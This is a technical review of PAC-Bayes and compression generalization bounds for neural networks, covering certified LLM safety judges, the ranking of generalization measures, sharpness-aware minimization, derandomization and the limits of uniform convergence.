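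The small adapter reduced accuracy. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and in every domain except database queries, distillation and quantization together lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Learning from a teacher made this loss smaller. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. With a standard LoRA adapter, even one of the smallest rank, the bound for Qwen3.5-4B was vacuous.

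A test set would give a stronger guarantee for a better model, the teacher. Holding out 4,096 mathematics problems, less than 1% of the total, would certify the teacher's accuracy to within about 2 points. The paper includes a test-set bound for labelled problems from a new distribution.

### Language models as safety judges

Companies use language models as judges to check other models' output and block unsafe answers. Labelled examples of unsafe behaviour can be scarce, so a guarantee that doesn't require held-out data is more attractive here. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned existing safety judges with small adapters and calculated compression bounds on the training examples.

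With adapters this small, most of the description can be overhead. The smallest adapter for Llama-Guard-3-8B has one trainable number for each of the model's 32 layers, which takes 64 bits in total at two bits per number. But quantization normally stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, which adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues reduced the total from 576 bits to 80 by using a single scale for all layers, a method they call LoRA-GT.

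For a hypothetical 5,000 labelled examples and a training error of 10%, their formula gives a certificate of about 26% for the 576-bit adapter and 16% for the 80-bit one. They tested five judges on four data sets and bounded both the error rate and the Brier score, which measures how far the judge's stated probabilities are from the correct answers. LoRA-GT gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations. They report that it had minimal effect on predictive performance, and that the size of the original model affected the bounds less than the complexity of the adapter did.

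Lamb and colleagues prefer such bounds to ones based on validation data, which use up scarce labels and give little insight into why a model generalizes.

The number of labels saved depends on how large a test set would give the same certificate. In the hypothetical case, holding out about 200 of the 5,000 examples would give the same 16% certificate at the same error rate, and holding out 1,000 would give 12.5%. The 80-bit adapter therefore saves the developer from holding out about 4% of the labels, while a 576-bit adapter would save less than 1%.

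Either kind of certificate applies only while the judged model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same.

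## Why a lower bound need not mean a lower test error

Most of the methods described so far succeed in lowering a bound, yet the resulting networks usually make at least as many errors as ordinarily trained ones. This may seem odd, because the case for training on a bound looks like a simple argument with three premises:

1. The bound is valid, so the risk of the trained model is at most B with high probability.
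2. Training lowers B.
3. A model with a lower B has a lower risk.

The theorems establish that the bounds are valid, and experiments confirm that gradient descent can lower them, but this doesn't mean the risk falls too. A bound equals the risk plus some slack, so it can fall because the risk falls or because the slack shrinks.

Suppose one network has a risk of 2% and a bound of 30%, and another has a risk of 4% and a bound of 16%. Both bounds are correct, but a procedure that minimizes the bound picks the second network, which makes twice as many errors. The slack, or the gap between bound and risk, differs by 16 percentage points and the risk by only 2, so the difference in slack determines which bound is lower. These numbers are close to real ones. The 600-unit network from the 2017 experiment had a test error of 1.8% after ordinary training, and 3.4% after the further training that gave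 it a certificate of 16.1%.

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so it still holds for the posterior chosen to minimize it. In the example, the chosen network's risk is therefore at most 16%, but a network with a higher bound could still have a lower risk. Proving that the network with the 16% bound is better would require showing that the other network's risk is above 16%, and an upper bound on that risk can't show this.

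A lower bound is reasonable evidence of a lower risk when the slack hardly varies between candidates. For example, the slack in a test-set bound depends only on the number of held-out examples and the error rate on them, so the candidate with the fewest held-out errors always has the lowest bound. Certificates with learned priors behave similarly as long as the KL divergence is small, so they can help to choose training settings. When the KL divergence makes up most of the bound, any change to the weights also changes the slack.

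### What minimizing a bound costs

The KL penalty pulls the posterior toward the prior whether or not the most accurate networks are near it. The formula for the bound determines how much extra training error a given reduction in KL can offset. For the 600-unit network, a reduction of 550 nats offsets 1.15 points of extra training loss under the square-root form, and about half a point of training error under the exact bound. These rates come from a proof that must cover unlucky samples and unfavourable distributions, and they may be far from the rate that would give the lowest risk. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL term, the test errors fell and the risk certificates rose.

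A low bound also requires weights that tolerate noise. A network that depends on precise weights can still do well on new data, but that precision makes the KL divergence large, which raises the bound.

Gradient descent minimizes a modified version of the certificate, which replaces the error rate with a surrogate loss and often replaces the exact bound with a looser formula. Either change can reverse the ranking of two posteriors. For example, one posterior might have a training error of 2% and a penalty of 0.12, and another a training error of 5% and a penalty of 0.08. The exact bounds are 17.0% and 18.5%, but the square-root form gives 26.5% and 25.0%. Training on the square-root form therefore favours the second posterior, which has the higher training error and the worse certificate.

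Finally, a penalty can improve a network only if ordinary training leaves some overfitting. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' ordinary fully connected network had a test error of 1.5% on MNIST, so even a perfect penalty could lower it by at most 1.5 percentage points. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) add that SGD may already limit complexity in the same way as the penalty. Penalizing the right quantity would then bring no improvement, and nobody can switch off this effect of SGD to check. They also warn that an extra term can make the loss harder to minimize.

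### How well bounds rank networks

A loose bound could still guide training if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested this for more than 40 measures, some taken from bounds and others from experiments. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The main comparison used 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for each combination of three values for seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. All the networks reached about the same low training loss, so ranking them by generalization gap was nearly the same as ranking them by test error.

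Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it orders every pair wrongly and 0 if it does no better than chance. A measure can score well by tracking a single setting. One that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the scores for the seven settings, which reduces the depth measure's score to 0.11.

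| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap, blurred by 2 points of random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

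The spectral-norm bound, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, ranked only about 23% of all pairs of networks correctly, so picking the network with the higher bound would have been right more often.

The 2017 procedure's KL penalty includes the distance from the initial weights, but networks that had moved further from those weights tended to generalize better. This doesn't prove that moving the weights further would help, since a setting such as the dropout rate could affect both the distance and the test error. But it doesn't support the idea that staying close to the initial weights makes a network more accurate.

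The PAC-Bayes bound ranked about 68% of pairs of networks correctly when only one setting differed. Its score varied from 0.71 for changes in learning rate to −0.09 for changes in width. It was impractical for Jiang and colleagues to optimize a posterior for each network, as Dziugaite and Roy did, so they found the largest random noise that kept the training error below 10% and compared it with the size of the weights. The sharpness bound replaces random noise with the most damaging change of a given size. It can never be tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound, yet it ranked the networks better. The best measure, which is not a bound, uses only the size of the change that the network can withstand, relative to each weight.

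The last row of the table helps put these scores in perspective. For networks with a test error of around 15%, testing each one on about 300 fresh images would produce random noise of 2 points. When networks differed in only one setting, the best measure did slightly better than such a test and the PAC-Bayes bound did worse.

An average score can also hide situations where a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory should be judged by its worst prediction. They tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in only one respect, such as three layers versus four. They trained ten networks in each setting and counted how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization, leaving out comparisons where the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

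Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one change of settings. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would help, but the effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth went from three to four layers and failed completely when it went from four to five. Changes in width mostly made too little difference to test, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter.

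The two studies disagree about whether any measure predicts how generalization changes with depth. Jiang and colleagues found several that did so well, but on CIFAR-10 Dziugaite and colleagues found none that was much better than a coin flip, even on average. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues' did not. How well a measure predicts generalization in one family of networks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do so in another.

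Dziugaite and colleagues also use a support vector machine to illustrate how a quantity can predict the risk without affecting it. This linear classifier chooses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its risk is at most about ρ × (size of the weights)/n, where ρ limits the size of the inputs and n is the number of examples. Small weights indicate that the classes are far apart, so the bound can be close to the risk. But the classifier's answers depend only on the direction of the weight vector. Halving all the weights after training halves the value of the formula without changing any answers, so an optimizer that lowered the formula this way would not lower the risk. The bound would also no longer apply, because the scores would no longer meet the condition.

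### Why some slack is unavoidable

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that if a network has enough capacity to fit many different rules, no formula that uses only the training data and the trained network can be close to the risk in every case. Researchers therefore can't avoid all such failures by finding a better formula of this kind.

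A simplified version of the argument uses 1,000 images with labels set by coin flips, 500 of which form the training set. One algorithm ignores the training data and always outputs the same labelling, which happens to be correct, so its risk is zero. Another algorithm fits the 500 training images and guesses the rest. It gets about half of the other 500 wrong, so its risk is about 25%. Both classifiers fit all the training images, and the formula can't use the training data to determine whether the other labels are right. Any estimate of the risk must therefore be off by at least about 12.5 points for one of the algorithms. A valid upper bound must be at least about 25%, so it is loose for the classifier that makes no mistakes.

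The full theorem applies when the training set has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension. Any estimate then fails by about this much for roughly half the combinations of algorithm and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues chose natural cases, such as a set of ordinary photographs. The difficulty arises because the theorem assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the images.

A bound can do better if it accounts for the training algorithm. For example, a formula designed for SGD need not cover an algorithm that outputs the same labelling every time. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot both learn certain rules well and have a risk that is always easy to estimate. They illustrate this with rules from modular arithmetic that assign one of 11 labels. Any two of these rules agree on only one input in 11, so a learner that picks a rule has a risk of either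 zero or 91%. Even with a complete description of the learner, any estimate misses the true risk by 45 percentage points or more at least 40% of the time, while a random guess between the two possible values would be wrong half the time.

Gastpar and colleagues note that their theorems don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network, and don't apply to held-out data. They acknowledge that some researchers may not need a bound to be tight everywhere, since one can check how tight it is for a trained network. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the data or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. In PAC-Bayes, the prior plays this role. The bound is low only when networks with high prior probability fit the data. When they don't, the high bound gives little information about the risk.

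### Measures that move when accuracy does not

Zhang and Louis looked for cases where a measure changes but accuracy does not. The path norm of their ResNet-50, which had collapsed with Adam, returned to 100,000 or more when they lowered Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001. Corrupting the training labels raised the path norm at one of these learning rates and lowered it at the other. The test error behaved similarly at both learning rates.

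The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training images, slowly declining with SGD and continuing to rise with Adam. Zhang and Louis prove that such drift can be completely unrelated to what a network has learned. In networks with normalization layers, the overall size of the weights does not affect the output, so a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has an exact counterpart with an exponentially growing learning rate. Both runs compute the same function at every step, but the counterpart's weights, and any measure based on their size, can become far larger.

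The PAC-Bayes bound that Jiang and colleagues tested is less sensitive to the optimizer, but it gave nearly the same values for a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors clearly differed. The KL term in the compression bounds by Lotfi and colleagues likewise stayed almost the same across different amounts of training data and across MNIST and CIFAR-10.

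One objection is that the choice of optimizer affects what a network learns, so a good measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree that it should, but only when the network's predictions change too.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) had more success with a bound based on functions instead of weights. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, they start from the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. If that probability is high, the architecture is already biased towards functions that suit the data, and the bound is low. They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image data sets. It was informative, and it rose and fell with the test error when they changed the data, the architecture or the number of examples.

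However, this bound cannot serve as a training objective. It depends on the architecture and the data but not on the weights that training finds, so gradient descent cannot lower it. Valle-Pérez and Louis consider this insensitivity to the optimizer the bound's main shortcoming, and suggest that such bounds could help people choose architectures instead.

### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

PAC-Bayes bounds combine how much noise in the weights increases the training loss, usually called sharpness, with the distance from the prior, a form of complexity. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) argues that both are necessary. Small networks trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, so sharpness alone would rank them in the wrong order. But Jiang and colleagues found that removing the size of the weights from their sharpness measures made little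 difference.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the formulas combining sharpness and complexity were at fault. They kept the two quantities separate and compared only pairs of networks in which one was lower on both. If both quantities matter, that network should have the smaller generalization gap. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that contradict this prediction. Guessing would give about 50%. Sharpness here is the average rise in training loss when each weight receives random noise of about half its own size.

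| Networks compared | Complexity: size of weights | Complexity: size of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Four architectures together | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Several architectures and optimizers together | 27.0% | 6.6% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 40.0% | 31.3% |

The contradiction rate depended on the amount of noise used to measure sharpness. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity, the rate was 49.5% with infinitesimal changes and 3.4% with the larger noise. No pair of measures worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalization.

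These results are much better than any single formula had achieved, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the generalization gap here is the difference between test and training loss, not between error rates. A network with larger outputs is more confident, so each of its mistakes adds more to the loss. Output size could therefore correlate with the gap in loss even among networks that make the same number of mistakes. Second, the method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other is more complex. A training objective has to settle such cases by setting how much extra sharpness is acceptable for a given reduction in complexity.

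Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between a quantity that explains generalization and one that is useful to penalize. Weight decay often improves a network, although the size of the weights doesn't reliably predict which networks generalize well. A method can therefore improve accuracy even if the theory that inspired it doesn't explain why.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

The best-known method of this kind is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. It is also the strongest counterexample to the view that generalization bounds are no help in training better networks. Foret and colleagues start from a PAC-Bayes bound of the form

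expected loss on new data ≤ (highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights w) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²),

where h is an increasing function. To make the right-hand side small, a network needs a whole neighbourhood of weights with low training loss. Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the slope of the loss on a batch of examples at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This is an estimate of the worst point in the neighbourhood.
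3. Calculate the slope again at that point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step, using the slope from the worst point.

A step therefore needs two slope calculations instead of one. To make up for this, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs on the CIFAR data sets and reported the lower error of the two runs. The table shows some of their test errors. For ImageNet, it shows each method's best result within 400 epochs.

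| Data | Network | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, basic augmentation | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, AutoAugment, long training | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, AutoAugment | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as flipped or cropped ones. AutoAugment is a more elaborate form of augmentation. ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the network's layers during training.

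SAM improved every network in the CIFAR and ImageNet comparisons. The baselines were strong, because other researchers had tuned several of these networks heavily, and Foret and colleagues checked that their SGD results were at least as good as the published ones. SAM also did better on ImageNet when both methods used the same amount of computation. The ResNet-50 had an error of 21.4% after 200 epochs of SAM and 22.3% after 400 epochs of SGD.

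The gains were largest where ordinary training overfitted most. For the PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, SAM lowered the error by 5.1 points with basic augmentation, but by only 0.3 points with AutoAugment and ShakeDrop. In another experiment, Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10. SGD then reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and SAM reached 77.9%.

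### What SAM leaves out of the bound

SAM does not minimize the bound that inspired it. Foret and colleagues replaced the term h with ordinary weight decay, whose strength is a free setting, because the exact form of h depends heavily on the details of the proof. They chose ρ by testing several values on a validation set. The uphill step approximates the worst point, and they left second-order terms out of the gradient; accuracy fell when they put those terms back. SAM also looks for the worst point separately for each batch, or for each processor's share of a batch, whereas the bound refers to the whole training set.

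The quantity that SAM minimizes is not an upper bound on the risk, so the trained network has no certificate. But SAM avoids most of the drawbacks of training on a bound. It uses a single set of weights without permanent noise, it has no prior keeping those weights near their starting point, and the strength of each penalty is tuned rather than derived from a proof.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that the bound doesn't explain SAM's success either. The proof concerns the average loss when random noise is added to the weights. Then replacing that average with the worst case only loosens the bound. Using the worst case for each small batch loosens it again, because each batch can have its own worst change to the weights, which raises the average loss at least as much as one change shared by all the examples.

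The bound therefore suggests that training with random noise should work best, then SAM on the whole training set, then SAM on small batches. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried all three with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Random noise helped only marginally, and SAM on the whole training set brought no substantial improvement. Only SAM on small batches of 128 examples clearly lowered the test error.

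Flatness doesn't fully account for the improvement either. Foret and colleagues confirmed that SAM finds much flatter minima. In one network, the steepest curvature of the loss was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found flatter minima that generalize worse. Networks trained by SAM with batches of 1,024 were flatter than networks trained by SGD with batches of 128, but had higher test errors, at 6.80% versus 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% versus 25.06% on CIFAR-100. All these networks fitted their training data perfectly.

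For a linear model, sharpness can fail to indicate which weights generalize better. If we choose the worst weight change of size ρ separately for each example, that change lowers the example's score by ρ times the size of the input, whatever the weights are. All the weight settings that minimize the training loss are then equally sharp, even though some may generalize better than others.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two simpler explanations for the advantage of small groups. Finding the worst point more accurately, with ten uphill steps instead of one, didn't lower the test error. The benefit also remained without batch normalization, which behaves differently for small groups. They suggest that SAM changes which of the many perfect fits gradient descent reaches. They prove this for a simple type of linear network. In that network, SAM finds solutions that generalize better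 on certain problems, and the effect is stronger when SAM treats each example separately.

SAM is therefore evidence that bounds can be a useful source of ideas, but not that lowering a bound lowers the test error, since the versions of SAM closest to the bound hardly reduced it.

### PAC-Bayes training reported as competitive

A few studies report that networks trained on an actual PAC-Bayes objective are about as accurate as networks trained the ordinary way. This result is less meaningful if the ordinary training was weak.

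On MNIST, Rivasplata and colleagues reported that two PAC-Bayes objectives with random priors reached about the same test accuracy as SGD with momentum. This would be the clearest case of matching test accuracy, because nearly all the learning took place while the bound was the objective. However, Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' 13-layer network, trained with PAC-Bayes, matched a plain baseline with a test error between 15% and 16%. Foret and colleagues' WideResNet reached 3.5% using SGD with basic augmentation and weight decay. Part of the difference comes from the architecture, but PAC-Bayes training still only equalled a baseline that clearly left room for improvement.

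Augmentation is awkward for bound-based training because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, altered copies of an image are not independent examples. The copies can help train the network, but they cannot count as additional examples in the bound, so they do not reduce the penalty.

*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) presents a PAC-Bayes training method that works with losses that have no upper limit, such as ordinary cross-entropy, without capping or rescaling them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller throughout training than with ordinary training. A smaller gap can come from lower training accuracy as well as higher test accuracy, so it doesn't by itself show that the network is better. The paper describes the method's test accuracy as competitive.

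The most informative comparison in that paper involves graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The baseline was AdamW, a standard optimizer with weight decay, tuned over learning rate, weight decay, added noise and dropout. The paper reports the highest test accuracy from this search, which slightly inflates the baseline's result because the test data helped to choose its settings. The PAC-Bayes method used one fixed learning rate for all the graph networks and still reached competitive accuracy, which suggests that the bound can replace much of the tuning that ordinary training needs. That saves the developer work, which is a different benefit from a lower test error.

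## What the guarantee says about an ordinarily trained network

Most of the certificates described so far cover a network with permanent noise in its weights, a heavily compressed network, or one retrained to lower its bound. People usually deploy the network that ordinary training produces, and they want to understand why it succeeds. A guarantee for a modified network does not automatically carry over to the original. Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% certificate does not cover the SGD network they started from, although that network made about half as many test errors as the certified one.

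### From a distribution to one network

Derandomization turns a bound for a stochastic network into a bound for a fixed predictor, most easily a majority vote over the posterior. When the vote is wrong on an example, at least half of the posterior's networks are wrong on it, so the vote's risk is at most twice the stochastic network's. This doubles the 16.1% certificate to 32.2%, which is probably pessimistic because voting tends to reduce errors. The new bound still does not cover the network trained by SGD.

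Another option is to draw one network from the posterior and keep it. In 2021, Viallard and colleagues developed bounds for such a network, known as disintegrated bounds. The probability that these bounds hold is over the draw of both the weights and the data, and the chosen network's weights still include one sample of the noise.

The network at the posterior's mean has no noise, and if the posterior is centred on weights found by SGD, this mean network is the ordinary network. If the loss were a convex function of the weights, the loss at the mean could never exceed the average loss, and the bound would also hold for the mean network. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so most earlier proofs rely on margins, the amounts by which the right answer's score exceeds the next best. Suppose the noise never changes any output by more than γ/4. When the mean network errs, every noisy network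 then has a margin of at most γ/2. If a noisy network's margin on a training example is at most γ/2, the mean network's margin on that example is at most γ. The resulting bound therefore counts training examples with margins below γ as errors. The noise must also be small enough to satisfy the condition on every possible input, which makes the KL divergence large.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate the exact price without margins. Let J be the loss of the mean network minus the average loss of the noisy ones. Then

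risk of the mean network ≤ its training loss + PAC-Bayes penalty + (J on new data − J on the training data).

The term in brackets is itself a generalization gap, and it is small if noise affects the loss similarly on new examples and training examples. For smooth losses, it is at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples. This limit grows with the size of the weights, the amount of noise, and how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the weights. More noise therefore raises the limit but lowers the KL divergence, so the best bound balances the two.

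For networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, the bounds equal 100% at the true sample size. To compare them, Lemire Paquin and colleagues evaluated the formulas as if there were 100 billion training examples. They also replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values seen during training, which makes the results optimistic. Doubling the width slightly lowered the test error but raised their bound by about 21% or 30%, depending on the learning rate, and an earlier margin bound by 69% or 37%. Both bounds therefore moved in the opposite direction from the test error, though the new one rose less.

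The formula was more useful as a source of ideas for training. Penalizing how sharply an eight-layer convolutional network's outputs change with its weights raised its CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%, using batches of 4,096 images. The baseline had a tuned learning rate but no other regularization, so this doesn't show that the penalty beats well-tuned ordinary training. As with SAM, the penalty is a simplified version of one part of the bound and provides no certificate.

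### Removing the slack from rescaling

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can raise or lower the KL divergence without changing the network's outputs. With one hidden unit, if the incoming weight is multiplied by a large λ and the outgoing weight is divided by λ, the divergence grows in proportion to λ². *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* searches for the best rescaling, which removes some of this excess divergence without adding a term to the bound.

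A unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights shows where the reduction comes from. In the paper's MNIST experiments, the prior's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior's 0.03. This difference adds about 3 nats per weight to the KL divergence, or 2,390 for the unit. Multiplying the incoming weights and their noise by ten, and dividing the outgoing weights and their noise by ten, lowers the contribution of 784 weights and raises that of only 10, so the noise's total contribution falls to about 640 nats.

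This is close to the fourfold reduction in KL divergence that was typical in the experiments. That reduction halved the bounds because the penalty depends on the square root of the KL divergence. The MNIST networks had 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and averaged 97.5% test accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 network had 5.2 million weights and an accuracy of 86%.

The posteriors in these experiments are centred on the weights that SGD found, whereas the centres moved in the 2017 experiments. The certified networks are therefore closer to ordinary ones than those from 2017, though they are still stochastic. The proof that the search finds the best rescaling assumes a prior centred on zero, but Dziugaite and Roy got much better bounds from a prior centred on the initial weights, so the two improvements may not combine.

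### Bounding disagreement with a certified network

The disagreement bounds by Bazinet and colleagues cover the ordinary network, or target, without changing it. The target can err on an example only if the certified second network, the surrogate, errs too or the two give different answers. Therefore

risk of the target ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that the two disagree.

The added term is a binomial test-set bound on the disagreement. The table shows its size for two kinds of surrogate, both started from a network trained on part of the data.

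| Data | Surrogate | Surrogate's test error | Surrogate's bound | Added for disagreement | Bound on target | Target's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | compressed | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.0 points | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | PAC-Bayes | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.5 points | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | compressed | 15.0% | 20.2% | 14.9 points | 35.1% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAC-Bayes | 11.3% | 14.0% | 14.1 points | 28.1% | 5.8% |

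These are real guarantees for unmodified networks. For the same CIFAR-10 network, a norm-based bound on the error was about 4 × 10²¹%, and a bound based on partitioning the inputs was 90.6%, no better than guessing.

The method penalizes a target for being more accurate than its surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate errs on 15.0% of test images and the target on 5.8%, so they must disagree on at least 9.2%. Even with unlimited data, the bound on the target could not fall below about 24%, the sum of the surrogate's error and this minimum disagreement. A target with the same error rate as the surrogate could get a lower bound if the two made the same mistakes.

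One remedy is to train the surrogate to imitate the target on unlabelled data. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models that classify product reviews, using a loss with a maximum of 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, and their test losses were 0.012 and 0.010. Because the surrogate also learned from the examples used to measure disagreement, its description length counts twice in the bound.

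The disagreement bound can also compare two models when neither has an informative certificate. For each of these language models, a version stored at four bits per weight disagreed with the original on at most about 2% of reviews. Compression bounds often cover only a quantized copy, but the original's error rate is at most the copy's bound plus the rate at which the two disagree, so a small disagreement rate loosens the guarantee only slightly.

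### Where uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter doubt that better versions of the usual proofs will ever explain why ordinary networks generalize. They want a bound to be small, to change with width and depth as the error does, to apply to the network SGD produces without modifying it, to rise when more labels are random, and to fall with more data at the same rate as the error. No bound they knew of in 2019 met all five criteria.

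They tested the last requirement on five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer, trained on MNIST with a batch size of one. They trained each network until it classified 99% of its training images correctly by a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training images. But the weights moved further from their initial values as m grew, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to m. Two well-known bounds that depend on these quantities grew in proportion to m^0.68. Quadrupling the data therefore cut the test error by about 45% but multiplied the bounds by 2.6. This trend is not universal, since the bounds scaled better with larger batches.

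In their linear example, a uniform bound must fail even though learning succeeds. Each input has a signal part, which always points in the direction of the label, and a noise part made of D random Gaussian numbers. The classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step on m examples. Its signal weights then point in the right direction, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

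In this set-up, the signal adds 4 to the score of the right answer on every example. On a training example, the stored noise matches the example's noise and adds about 32 more. On a fresh example, the two noise vectors are unrelated and nearly perpendicular. If D is 1,000 times m, the stored noise typically shifts the score by about 1, so the classifier gets roughly one fresh example in 25,000 wrong.

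Reversing the noise in every training example gives an equally probable data set, but the stored noise then subtracts 32 and the classifier gets every example wrong. A two-sided uniform bound limits how far training error can be above or below risk for every classifier it covers. It may exclude a small fraction of possible data sets, but they must be the same data sets for every classifier. It therefore cannot exclude each classifier's own reversed data set, so the bound must be close to 100%.

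The failure also occurs in a neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training points.

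### Which PAC-Bayes bounds the argument reaches

In the linear example, the training error exceeds the risk. This is harmless to a user who wants only an upper limit on the risk, and a purely one-sided bound could ignore it. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that existing PAC-Bayes bounds, although they look one-sided, are no lower than the two-sided limit in these settings. The theorem from the 2017 experiment limits kl(q ‖ p), which is large whenever q is far above or far below p.

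In the linear example, a stochastic classifier centred on the trained weights can add noise with a variance of at most about 0.5 to each noise weight before the added noise drowns out the signal. With a zero-centred Gaussian prior that treats all the noise weights alike, the KL divergence is then about 31 nats per training example, and the bound is vacuous.

The argument does not apply to a posterior that training has moved away from those weights. If the centre of the noise weights is shifted to zero, a suitable prior reduces the total KL divergence to about 8 nats, regardless of the number of examples. Dziugaite and Roy needed this kind of movement for their bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that a classifier without the stored noise has an informative bound, but they deny that this fully explains why the original classifier generalizes. They suggest that compression, added noise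 and further optimization may all work by suppressing such irregularities.

Nagarajan and Kolter's results don't rule out bounds that use a prior learned from part of the data. In the modified linear problem, such a prior lowered the bound from about 110% to 15%. The prior already contains the noise stored from the first examples, so the bound has to cover only what the remaining examples add. The results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay, which ordinary training often includes.

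### Analysing a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that no useful uniform bound covers the learned classifier in such examples. They apply uniform convergence to a similar predictor Q instead and account for the difference separately. On average over training sets, the generalization gap of the learned classifier h equals

(risk of h − risk of Q) + (generalization gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h).

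Only the middle term needs uniform convergence. A good Q does not depend on some details of the training data. It makes more training errors than h, but its generalization gap is easier to bound.

In one of their examples, which resembles the linear one, inputs are strings of bits and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on inputs that are not in the training set but become a training input when every bit is flipped. A new input is almost never one of these opposites. But the set of all these opposites is as typical a data set as the original, and the classifier gets nearly all of it wrong.

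Negrea and colleagues construct Q by redrawing the first k bits of every training input at random for each prediction. The classifier then errs on a given opposite only if the redrawn bits match, which happens with a probability of about 2^−k. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits is enough for their theorem to limit the original classifier's average generalization gap to about 1.4%.

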